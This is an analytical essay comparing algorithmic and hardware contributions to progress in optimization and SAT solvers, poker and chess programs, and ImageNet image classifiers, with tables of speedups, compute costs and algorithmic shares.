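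| Comparison | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model, 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| Linear programs, 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
| Mixed integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |

The last of these shares depends on how one counts the problems that the old solvers failed to solve. The factor of 50 covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day and that took long enough to time. On the standard benchmark of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a day on the modern computer, while the new ones typically solved those in under two minutes. One can include such failures by counting them as if the old solver had finished exactly at the time limit. The algorithmic gain is then 37-fold with a one-hour limit, which puts the share at 55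 percent, and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, which puts it at 66 percent. Koch and colleagues show that harsher penalties for failure can push the apparent gain above 8,000-fold, and they recommend reporting the 50-fold speedup and the newly solvable problems separately.

Other choices lower algorithms' share. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores while the old ones mostly used one, so the factor of 50 includes some gains from extra computation. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on the benchmark problems. The hardware factor of 20 is small because old code cannot use most of what newer chips offer, such as extra cores and new instructions. Moore's law over 20 years would give a factor of about 1,000. Using that as K lowers the share for mixed integer programming from 57 to 36 percent.

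The annual rate matters more for the scarcity hypothesis than the share does. A 50-fold gain in 20 years is about 22 percent a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain for language models in nine years, which means algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled every year. The solver figure is too low because it leaves out problems that only became solvable later, but the gap is very large. Mixed integer programming has the higher algorithmic share mainly because its K was so small.

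Earlier studies found bigger gains on harder problems. From 1997 to 2002, the solver CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average at mixed integer programming, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. From the 2002 version to the 2012 version, the gain was 4.7-fold overall and up to 79-fold on hard problems. Some of the difference is a selection effect, since a problem counts as hard if the old version happened to do badly on it. Still, as in the time-leap experiment, algorithms helped most where the old method needed the most computation.

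Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of the solver company Gurobi designed and ran one widely cited analysis, covering 21 years of solver releases on fixed hardware, and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. But a time limit in the tests cut off the older solvers more often, which made them look better than they were.

### Algorithms that fit the processor

A mixed integer solver first ignores the requirement that some variables be whole numbers and solves the easier linear program. If the answer calls for 2.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and keeps splitting until the answers are whole. The benchmark problem bell5 needed 687,056 cases and 411 seconds with old code on the Pentium III. New code on a modern computer needed 915 cases and 0.03 seconds. Most of this gain came from the algorithm, since a faster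 processor does not reduce the number of cases.

SAT solvers are harder to divide this way. A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. Chaff's designers took this into account. Their solver tracks only two entries in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false, so it reads far less memory. Kissat, the 2020 winner, estimates how often it has read from the cache and uses this to decide when to switch between search modes, according to *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021).

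MapleSat19 solved the most formulas of any solver on the 2019 computer, but the fewest of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that one reason is strong tuning to modern hardware. The measured gain from 20 years of work on SAT solvers therefore depends on both the algorithms and the machine used to test them.

Chips now improve largely by adding cores, which help a mixed integer solver work on many cases at once. The best algorithms try to reduce the number of cases, which can leave less work for the extra cores. Koch and colleagues note that advances in hardware and algorithms supported each other more in the past.

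### Rules that keep budgets small

Solver researchers do not seem to have been short of computing power, even though a typical run takes minutes or hours on one machine. Koch's team works with a supercomputing center, and Koch's slides on the 2022 study describe a run with 103,680 processor cores on one hard problem from 2003.

Competition rules also help explain the small budgets. In the main track of the 2020 SAT Competition, each solver ran on a single processor core for at most 5,000 seconds per formula. With 400 formulas, one entry could use at most about 556 processor hours, or just under three days on an eight-core machine. A richer team could run more experiments beforehand but could not use more computing power in the competition itself. The rules also limited each author to four sequential solvers and banned entries that combined solvers from different groups.

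Public tests of optimization software also limit computing time. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, updated 2026) lists a limit of two hours per problem on one desktop-class processor for mixed integer programs. The standard set of 240 problems includes only those that at least one solver can finish within four hours. Problems that would need a supercomputer are therefore missing from the benchmark and from most of the evidence on progress.

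The rules create an artificial scarcity, and the field has kept finding better algorithms, which seems to support the incentive reading. The 2020 competition received 64 entries for the main track, which had the smallest budget, 14 for the parallel track and six for the cloud track, where solvers ran on many machines at once. These counts are weak evidence about researchers' motives, because the cloud track was new that year and parallel solvers are harder to build.

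Commercial competition is another reason to improve algorithms at a fixed budget. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi advertised that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress on 99 of the 240 benchmark problems. Gurobi apologized before the conference ended, and the owners of both rivals withdrew from Mittelmann's public tests. Companies with plenty of computing power have also entered the market. Alibaba launched a solver in 2020 and Huawei in 2021, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026). Scarcity can hardly be their motive, and Acemoglu's market-size effect fits better, since many customers would run the same solver.

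### What more computing power buys

A simpler explanation for small budgets is that extra computing power often helps little. Koch and colleagues found that letting the old solvers run for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more problems, whereas better algorithms solved 149 more on the standard benchmark alone.

The same is true of SAT solvers on parallel machines. In 2020 the best single-core solver solved 264 formulas. The best parallel solver, using 32 threads and the same 5,000-second limit, solved 283, so about 32 times as much computation brought 19 more formulas. Four years of work on algorithms, from the 2016 winner to Kissat, brought 39 more on the SAT Museum's 2022 set. A 64-thread version of the parallel solver solved only 271, probably because threads compete for memory. Froleyks and colleagues found that running a few single-core solvers one after another beat every parallel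 solver.

Clause learning makes it harder to split a formula between many machines, because the machines have to share the clauses they learn, and a clause learned by one can make another's work unnecessary. As a result, a faster processor helps a SAT solver much more than additional processors do. In the time-leap experiment, moving from the 1999 computer to the 2019 one raised the new solvers' average from 94 to 191.

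Two cases show that large amounts of computing power can help once somebody finds a suitable algorithm. Mallob-Mono, the winner of the 2020 cloud track, solved 299 formulas in 1,000 seconds on a network of machines, more than the winner of the parallel track solved in 5,000 seconds. Cube-and-conquer uses a slower but more careful search to split a formula into as many as a million smaller ones, then gives each to an ordinary clause-learning solver. Mathematicians used it to solve the Pythagorean triples problem, proving that the whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c².

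Both methods are algorithmic advances that are useful only with a great deal of compute. Researchers who had always been limited to 5,000 seconds on one core would have had no reason to develop them. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that researchers look for algorithms suited to the budgets they expect, and also the argument that scarce compute slows algorithmic progress.

Results on the largest optimization problems have been mixed. Supercomputers solved two old benchmark problems that ordinary machines had not, but the run with 103,680 cores only improved the best known answer to its problem. Nobody could solve a linear programming problem with 29 million variables when researchers published it in 2008. Solving it took 139 days a year later, and 16.5 hours on 88 cores with modern code roughly a decade after that. Ordinary computers of 2008 could not have held the problem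 in memory, so hardware was a limit in this case.

Graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, have not helped these solvers much so far. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them in 2020. In Mittelmann's 2026 results on 65 linear programs, the solver COPT averaged 21.2 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 25.3 seconds on an ordinary Intel processor, which solved one more problem. Graphics processors are good at dense blocks of arithmetic, but the matrices in most optimization problems are mainly zeros.

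This evidence suggests that causation may run opposite to the scarcity hypothesis. If more compute solves few additional problems, nobody has much reason to spend more on it. Budgets and K then stay small, and algorithms get a large share of the progress even if researchers never thought about saving compute. The incentive reading could still be partly true, but the evidence from solvers is not enough to establish it, because no comparable group of solver researchers worked with fast-growing budgets.

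Solvers allow a rough check of Robin Hanson's prediction on Overcoming Bias that progress in serial algorithms would slow once serial hardware did. Single cores stopped getting much faster during the 2000s. The SAT competition's main track allows only serial solvers, and its winners kept improving. On the 2022 formulas, the best result in the table rose by 58 between 2006 and 2014 and by 79 between 2014 and 2021. Progress in mixed integer programming did slow, from a 12-fold gain in the five years to 2002 to a 4.7-fold gain in the next ten, although the two studies used different problems and a time limit hid part of the later gain. If faster hardware were the main source of new algorithms, progress in SAT solvers should have slowed too.

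## Poker and chess programs

Games let researchers compare programs by having them play each other. In poker, the compute used for the best programs rose to supercomputer scale and then fell more than a thousandfold within two years. Strong chess programs have run on ordinary computers for decades, and many old versions still work, so testers can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones, much as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers.

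### Why hidden cards make poker hard

A chess program can look a few moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and pick the move that leads to the best position. This fails in poker, because the value of a position depends on what the players believe about each other's cards. Those beliefs depend on how each player would have acted with every other hand. For example, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold whenever that player bets.

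*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates a problem with limited lookahead using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent. Suppose a program moves first, in secret, and looks one move ahead, assuming its opponent will play this strategy. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth zero on average, so the program has no reason to prefer the right mixture to playing rock every time, which a real opponent would soon beat by switching to paper.

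Poker programs look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in the better seat. Solving such a game means finding an equilibrium.

The smallest poker game that people play seriously is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that the game has fewer possible states than checkers, but that progress on it was much slower. A poker program first won a meaningful match against professionals 17 years after a checkers program first won a game against the world champion.

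### How counterfactual regret minimization works

Early methods listed every possible strategy and found the best mixture by linear programming. The lists became too long to use even for very small games. A six-card game with only 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that involve no randomness. A decision point here groups together the situations a player cannot tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards. A formulation from the 1990s avoided the list, but its memory use grew with the square of the number of decision points.

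*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), introduced in 2007, needs memory proportional only to the number of decision points. The program plays against itself, choosing actions at random at first. At each decision point, it calculates how much better it would have done by always choosing a given action there than by following its current mix of actions. It weights this difference, called the action's *regret*, by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player were trying to reach it. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption about the player. The program adds up the regrets over many rounds and plays each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions whose total is negative.

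Suppose a player can fold, call or raise, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. We measure the weighted values in chips relative to folding, so folding is always worth 0.

- In round 1, calling is worth 3 and raising is worth −6. The mixture is worth (0 + 3 − 6)/3 = −1, so the regrets are +1 for folding, +4 for calling and −5 for raising. The next mixture is 20 percent fold, 80 percent call and no raises.
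- In round 2 the opponent has changed strategy too. Calling is now worth −1 and raising +4. The mixture is worth 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, so the new regrets are +0.8, −0.2 and +4.8. The totals are 1.8, 3.8 and −0.2.

Raising is now clearly the best action, but its total is still slightly negative, so the program will not raise in round 3 either. In a large game, an action can take many rounds to recover from a bad start. The current mixture may also keep swinging back and forth, so CFR uses the average of all its mixtures. In two-player games of this kind, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

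*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) changed one line of this procedure. Whenever a total falls below zero, CFR+ resets it to zero. In the example, raising would start round 2 at 0 instead of −5 and finish it at 4.8, and the next mixture would be 17 percent fold, 37 percent call and 46 percent raise. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In Tammelin's tests, on a one-card game and on part of a no-limit game, CFR+ converged more than ten times faster than CFR.

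The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes Tammelin as a "hobbyist scientist". CFR+ worked well on toy games and then on a game with trillions of decision points, so in this case small experiments did predict what would happen at scale. Later variants have beaten it, including one in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) that outperformed it in every game tested. CFR+ does relatively poorly when some available actions are very bad mistakes.

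### From toy games to full games

The games that researchers could solve became far larger in nine years. The table counts decision points after merging symmetric ones, such as those where the hands differ only in which suit is which.

| Year | Game | Decision points | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, invented for research | 3.9 million | Linear programming |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold'em | 38 billion | CFR |
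| 2014 | Full heads-up limit hold'em | 13.8 trillion | CFR+ |

The last game is about 3.5 million times the size of the first. In Bowling and colleagues' experience, a game with a thousand times as many decision points takes at least a thousand times as much computation. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 23 over nine years, so better methods and bigger budgets must account for the remaining factor of about 150,000. Game sizes alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

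The 2014 solution took a lot of computing power. Bowling's team ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The team ran 1,579 passes through the game in 68.5 days, at about an hour each, which used 900 core-years. Storing the numbers at ordinary precision would have taken 262 terabytes, but the team compressed them to under 11 terabytes. The numbers compressed well partly because CFR+ leaves so many totals at exactly zero.

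The resulting program, Cepheus, would lose on average 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand to a perfect opponent. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. At that rate, someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not be confident of coming out ahead.

How fast poker programs improved depends on the measure, as it does in other fields. The University of Alberta's 2007 entry in the annual computer poker competition would have lost 298 mbb to a perfect opponent, and its 2011 entry would have lost 106. Against Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly but does not seek out an opponent's weaknesses, they lost only 27 and 8. The 2009 entry did better than its predecessor against Cepheus but would have done much worse against a perfect opponent.

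No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount. The two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer could pass through it even once. Three techniques made it manageable:

- *Abstraction* replaces the game with a smaller one. A program might treat bets of $100 and $101 as the same, or a king-high flush and a queen-high flush as the same hand. The program Libratus sorted 2.4 billion possible fourth-round hands into 1.25 million groups, as its creators explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm (2017)).
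- *Sampling* updates the regrets from simulated hands instead of passing through the whole game. Libratus also usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the calculation about three times faster.
- *Search during play* recalculates a more detailed strategy for the part of the game the players have reached. The program has to check that the new strategy does not reward the opponent for steering the game there.

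According to *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), the standard approach before 2017 was to solve a simplified version of the game in advance, and search during play was the breakthrough that led to victories over professionals. Libratus's results support this. Using only its precomputed strategy, it lost to the previous best program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 ± 15 mbb. With search, it won by 63 ± 28 mbb. It then beat four top professionals by 147 mbb over 120,000 hands.

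### What the programs cost

The next table gives the compute each team used to prepare its program and the number of cores the program used while playing. Only the Pluribus team published a cost, $144, based on 2019 cloud prices. The other costs use the same rate, about 1.2 cents per core-hour, and ignore differences in memory and processor speed.

| Program | Game | Core-hours to prepare | Cores during play | Cost at 2019 rate |
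|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Limit, two players | 7.9 million | Stored strategy | $92,000 |
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | No-limit, two players | 2 million | Stored strategy | $23,000 |
| Libratus (2017) | No-limit, two players | 15 million | 1,400 | $174,000 |
| Modicum (2018) | No-limit, two players | 700 | 4 | $8 |
| Pluribus (2019) | No-limit, six players | 12,400 | 28 | $144 |

The Libratus figures come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that training Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors just to play its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

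The drop after 2017 came mainly from a better search method. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the first two betting rounds, so it needed a very detailed stored strategy for them. A rival program, DeepStack, stopped its search early and used a neural network to estimate what each position was worth given both players' beliefs. Training that network took more than a million core-hours.

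Modicum also stops early, but then lets the opponent choose among a few ways of playing the rest of the hand, such as folding more often or raising more often. In the rock-paper-scissors game, always playing rock would now look bad, because the opponent could choose to play paper. Finding good replies to one fixed strategy takes roughly a thousandth of the computation needed to find an equilibrium, so Modicum's estimates need far less computation than DeepStack's.

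Brown and colleagues tested the parts of Modicum separately against Baby Tartanian8. Its stored strategy alone lost by 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Adding a search that assumed the opponent's strategy was fixed reduced the loss to 10. When the search instead let the opponent choose between strategies, Modicum won by 6, with a margin of error of 5.

Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8, which had used 2,900 times as much computing time in preparation. But Baby Tartanian8 only looks up its moves, while Modicum calculates during play, which takes about 20 seconds per hand on four cores. Over a match as long as Libratus's against the professionals, this adds up to at most 2,700 core-hours. Including it reduces the ratio to about 600, and a longer match would reduce it further. Modicum is also probably weaker than Libratus, which beat Baby Tartanian8 by a margin ten times as large.

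The formula for the algorithmic share assumes that computing budgets grow, but Modicum played slightly better than Baby Tartanian8 with a tiny fraction of Baby Tartanian8's budget. The formula therefore gives an algorithmic share far above 100 percent, which is not a sensible answer.

The comparison between Libratus and Pluribus, a 1,200-fold drop, is looser because the two programs play different games. Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand against groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. Its designers chose to keep it small enough to play on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory and expected that more memory and computation would make it stronger.

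### Was poker short of compute?

Poker research did not meet the definition of a compute-scarce field between 2015 and 2017. Its leading teams had time on supercomputers, and their largest compute allocations were about as big as academic researchers could get. The largest reductions in computing use came just afterwards, partly from the same people who had used the most. It seems more likely that better algorithms reduced the field's need for computing power than that scarce computing power led to better algorithms.

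Incentives could still explain some of it. Brown and colleagues motivated their method by the amount of computation Libratus's approach required, which would be even greater in games with longer sequences of moves. Researchers with a lot of compute can still have reason to economize on it, and no-limit poker was too large to solve just by buying more. In Acemoglu's terms, compute was a poor substitute for ideas. But Noam Brown's reaction to the price of Pluribus, as quoted in the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*, was "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap." Because the saving was apparently unexpected, it is weak evidence that researchers were aiming for it.

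Scarcity may have mattered more in the early years. After the annual competition began in 2006, dozens of research groups and hobbyists worked on limit hold'em, and most of the hobbyists presumably did not have supercomputers. One of them developed CFR+, which made the 2014 solution feasible, though applying it to the full game still took 7.9 million core-hours.

Since Pluribus, ReBeL has combined search with learned estimates of positions and achieved the best results in two-player no-limit poker, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In other games with hidden information, researchers have mostly trained programs by having them play against themselves, sometimes on a huge scale, as OpenAI did to beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The methods that reduced the computing power needed for poker have not yet done the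 same for those games.

### Old chess engines on new machines

Chess ratings go back decades, but testers often change hardware and software together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings jumped in 2008 by about four years' worth of normal progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Grace found that the association had moved to a much faster computer at about the same time as a strong new version of the engine Rybka took the lead. Moving to the faster computer raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Ratings also jumped on other lists that had kept the same hardware, so the faster computer and the new software probably both contributed.

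Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) separates hardware gains from software gains more cleanly by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the best processors under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given eight times as much compute. The gap between the engines is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Playing an engine against its earlier versions is known to exaggerate the gap. Hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress and algorithms explain the other 50 to 70 percent.

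This calculation seems to understate the role of algorithms. Both gaps compare the engines on equal hardware, so they already leave out the gain from faster machines, and the 189 points should be added to them:

| Measure, 2013–2021 | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32× | 8× | 63% |
| Elo, independent list | 379 | 189 | 67% |
| Elo, Stockfish team's tests | 631 | 189 | 77% |

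The algorithms' share of about two thirds is higher than for most of the solvers. It is also higher than *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* would suggest, since that paper attributes about half of the progress or more to computing power. Hippke's result comes from one engine over eight years, in games lasting 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that it would hold for longer games. The 32-fold gain is about 54 percent a year, between the rates for mixed integer programming and language models.

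A longer gap in time between engines would be more informative but is hard to measure. Hippke also ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The result shows that Stockfish is better but not by how much. Based on the engines' published ratings, with Rebel rated on a 1990s machine, Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games.

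### Adapting to bigger computers

If developers always test their engines on current machines, some of what looks like better software may just be software that suits those machines. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 on the forum LessWrong for an experiment to find out how much. In Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the test consists of two matches:

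1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its own time, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its own time, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Suppose the new engine needs 1 percent of the old compute in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new compute in the second. The new algorithms are then 100 times as efficient at the task the old engine was built for and 10,000 times as efficient at the modern one. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers, so the gain depends on the amount of compute.

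To make the comparison fair, Christiano wanted to limit the new engine to the same amount of memory as the old machine and to remove opening books and tables of solved endgames. The first match can also understate progress if nobody still works on engines for tiny computers, so Christiano suggested using whichever modern engine plays best on a weak machine, even if the second match uses a different one.

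In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8 and recorded how its rating fell. It still played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on the equivalent of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms gave a gain equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. Hippke acknowledged in a comment that the test gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte of memory, an unusual amount for a 486.

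The advantage was smaller on 386-era machines from the 1980s. Hippke's explanation is that no algorithm can do much on a very slow computer. As with SAT solvers, this is evidence against the technology reading.

By a rough estimate from Hippke's curves, Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner, Fritz. Over the next two decades, hardware improved by much more than a factor of 1,000. Measured by the 1995 standard of play, algorithms therefore supplied at most 36 percent of the progress. Their share is much higher by the 2015 standard, because no practical amount of compute would have brought the 1995 engine up to that level.

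Diminishing returns explain much of the difference. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke estimated that doubling an engine's compute adds about 300 Elo points when the engine starts with very little, but only about 30 after some ten doublings. An old engine on a modern machine already gains little from each doubling, so matching a new engine that is 200 points stronger can take a huge amount of extra compute.

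These results make it likely that adaptation accounts for a good part of chess progress, but how much is unclear because nobody in the discussion completed both matches for the same pair of engines. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 covers only the second match, and the estimate for Fritz covers only the first.

Adaptation to bigger machines may be fairly shallow, as when developers tune an engine's settings for longer searches, or it may involve entirely new techniques that those machines make possible. *The future of computer chess*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, gives the example of graphics processors, which allowed neural networks to replace handwritten rules for judging positions. Early chess computers also had too little memory for some techniques, whatever their speed. If adaptation mostly means new techniques, a chess community stuck with 1995 hardware would have missed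 the gains from them.

Neural networks also make the gains harder to measure. Stockfish has used a small one to judge positions since version 12, so the 32-fold gain between versions 3 and 13 includes its effect. That figure counts only the compute used while playing, not the compute used to train the network. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that an engine's developers had gained with more compute than the old teams could afford, or at least to measure its effect separately. Hippke's test did neither, so some of the 63 percent it credits to algorithms comes from computing power.

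## Image classification on ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a photograph. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 researchers competed each year on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Hippke counted the compute a chess engine uses while playing, whereas researchers mostly count the compute used to train image classifiers.

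### Vision before 2012

The early contest winners relied on features that people had designed. A program described small patches of a photograph by fixed rules, such as recording the directions of edges, and combined the descriptions into a long list of numbers. A fairly simple classifier then learned which lists belonged to which category. Such programs won in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2 percent and in 2011 with 25.8 percent, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

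A convolutional neural network learns its own features. It slides small pattern detectors across the image, and later layers respond to combinations of the patterns earlier layers found. Researchers had trained such networks since the 1980s, but only on small images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that applying them to large numbers of high-resolution photographs had been "prohibitively expensive" until graphics processors became fast enough.

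AlexNet, a network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its error was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training data, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Training one network took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Some of its methods saved compute, such as a simpler type of artificial neuron that let a small test network learn six times faster. Others, such as dropout, used more. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorizing its examples, and it roughly doubled the training time. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster chips and larger datasets to improve their results without any new ideas.

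When compute was scarce, most vision researchers used human knowledge in place of computation rather than looking for ways to train neural networks with less compute. A team would do this if the elasticity of substitution between the two were high. This account comes largely from the people whose method won, and they also say that many researchers believed a vision system had to be designed by hand, whatever the cost of computing. Reviewers once rejected a neural network paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

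### Modern methods on a 1989 network

Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment on how much modern methods help when a network is tiny. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 adjustable parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

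Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, keeping the earlier changes each time:

| Change | Passes over the training data | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring mistakes in training | 23 | 87 |
| Modern procedure for adjusting the parameters | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler neurons | 80 | 32 |

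The errors fell by about 60 percent, mostly because of the last two changes, which stop a network from memorizing a small dataset. These methods would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. More training time alone would not have produced the same reduction in errors, because extra passes barely improved the original network.

More data also helped. With about seven times as many images, the old methods made 54 errors and the modern ones 24. Karpathy expected that any large further gain would need a bigger network, and so a bigger computer. Many of the best-known inventions since 1989, such as shortcuts that let signals skip layers, matter only in much larger networks. A miniature transformer that used about as much computation as the old network did worse.

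This counts against the technology reading of the scarcity hypothesis, because much of what researchers learned in 33 years did not help at the smallest scale. It is weaker evidence about the incentive reading, because Karpathy tried a handful of existing ideas, most of them developed for larger networks. A whole field confined to 1989 workstations might have found others that helped.

### The 44-fold gain

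Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by how much training compute each new design needed to reach a fixed accuracy. They used AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1 percent top-5 in their version, and trained 15 well-known networks, mostly from existing open-source code, until each one matched it. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of passes over the data by the number of images and the operations per image. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the network.

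The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record at some point. Hernandez and Brown's appendix labels the training totals as teraflop/s-days, but the numbers are consistent with the other columns only if the unit is 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the table gives them in FLOP.

| Network | Passes over the data | Billion operations to classify an image | Training FLOP | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
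| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44 |

The compute needed to train a neural network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

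The figure of 44 is sensitive to details. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks' learning rate, the size of each adjustment, declined during training, which often made them look two to four times more efficient. But nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little computation, so the experiment may have underestimated the gain.

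Which inventions get credit also depends on the accuracy target. ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57 percent, was one of the most important designs of the decade. But ResNet-50, a common version of it, needed 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match AlexNet's accuracy, about twice as much as GoogLeNet had needed a year earlier. VGG-11 also ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

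Three of the five networks that improved on AlexNet belong to families that their designers built for phones. This gives some support to the incentive reading, since phones have little computing power and designers responded by making networks that need less. But compute was scarce for running the networks, and the drop in training compute was a by-product. Phones are also an enormous market, so Acemoglu's market-size effect would predict the same research. EfficientNet came from an automated search through possible designs, and such a search can use a lot of compute even when the resulting network needs very little. The 44-fold figure leaves out the compute for that search because Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run.

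Because the target is fixed at its 2012 level, the measurement covers smaller training runs each year, from 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP down to 6 × 10¹⁵. Meanwhile, the largest AI training runs grew enormously. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute multiplies that growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, so it depends on the gain holding for runs millions of times larger than the ones they tested. They suspect the gain on large runs was bigger, partly because translation programs had improved faster than image classifiers.

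The 44-fold gain also excludes AlexNet's advance over hand-designed features. Hernandez and Brown argue that the first program to reach a new level often represents more algorithmic progress than all the later reductions in the compute needed to reach that level. Nobody can reliably measure AlexNet's advance without a curve showing how the older programs improved with more compute.

### Harder targets

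Hernandez and Brown also measured, less thoroughly, the compute needed to match ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9 percent. It fell 10-fold in about four years and halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate as for AlexNet's accuracy. Matching ResNet-50 took well over ten times as much compute as matching AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes over the data to match AlexNet, while a slightly larger version needed 71 to match ResNet-50. Over this modest range, efficiency improved at a similar rate for small and larger compute budgets.

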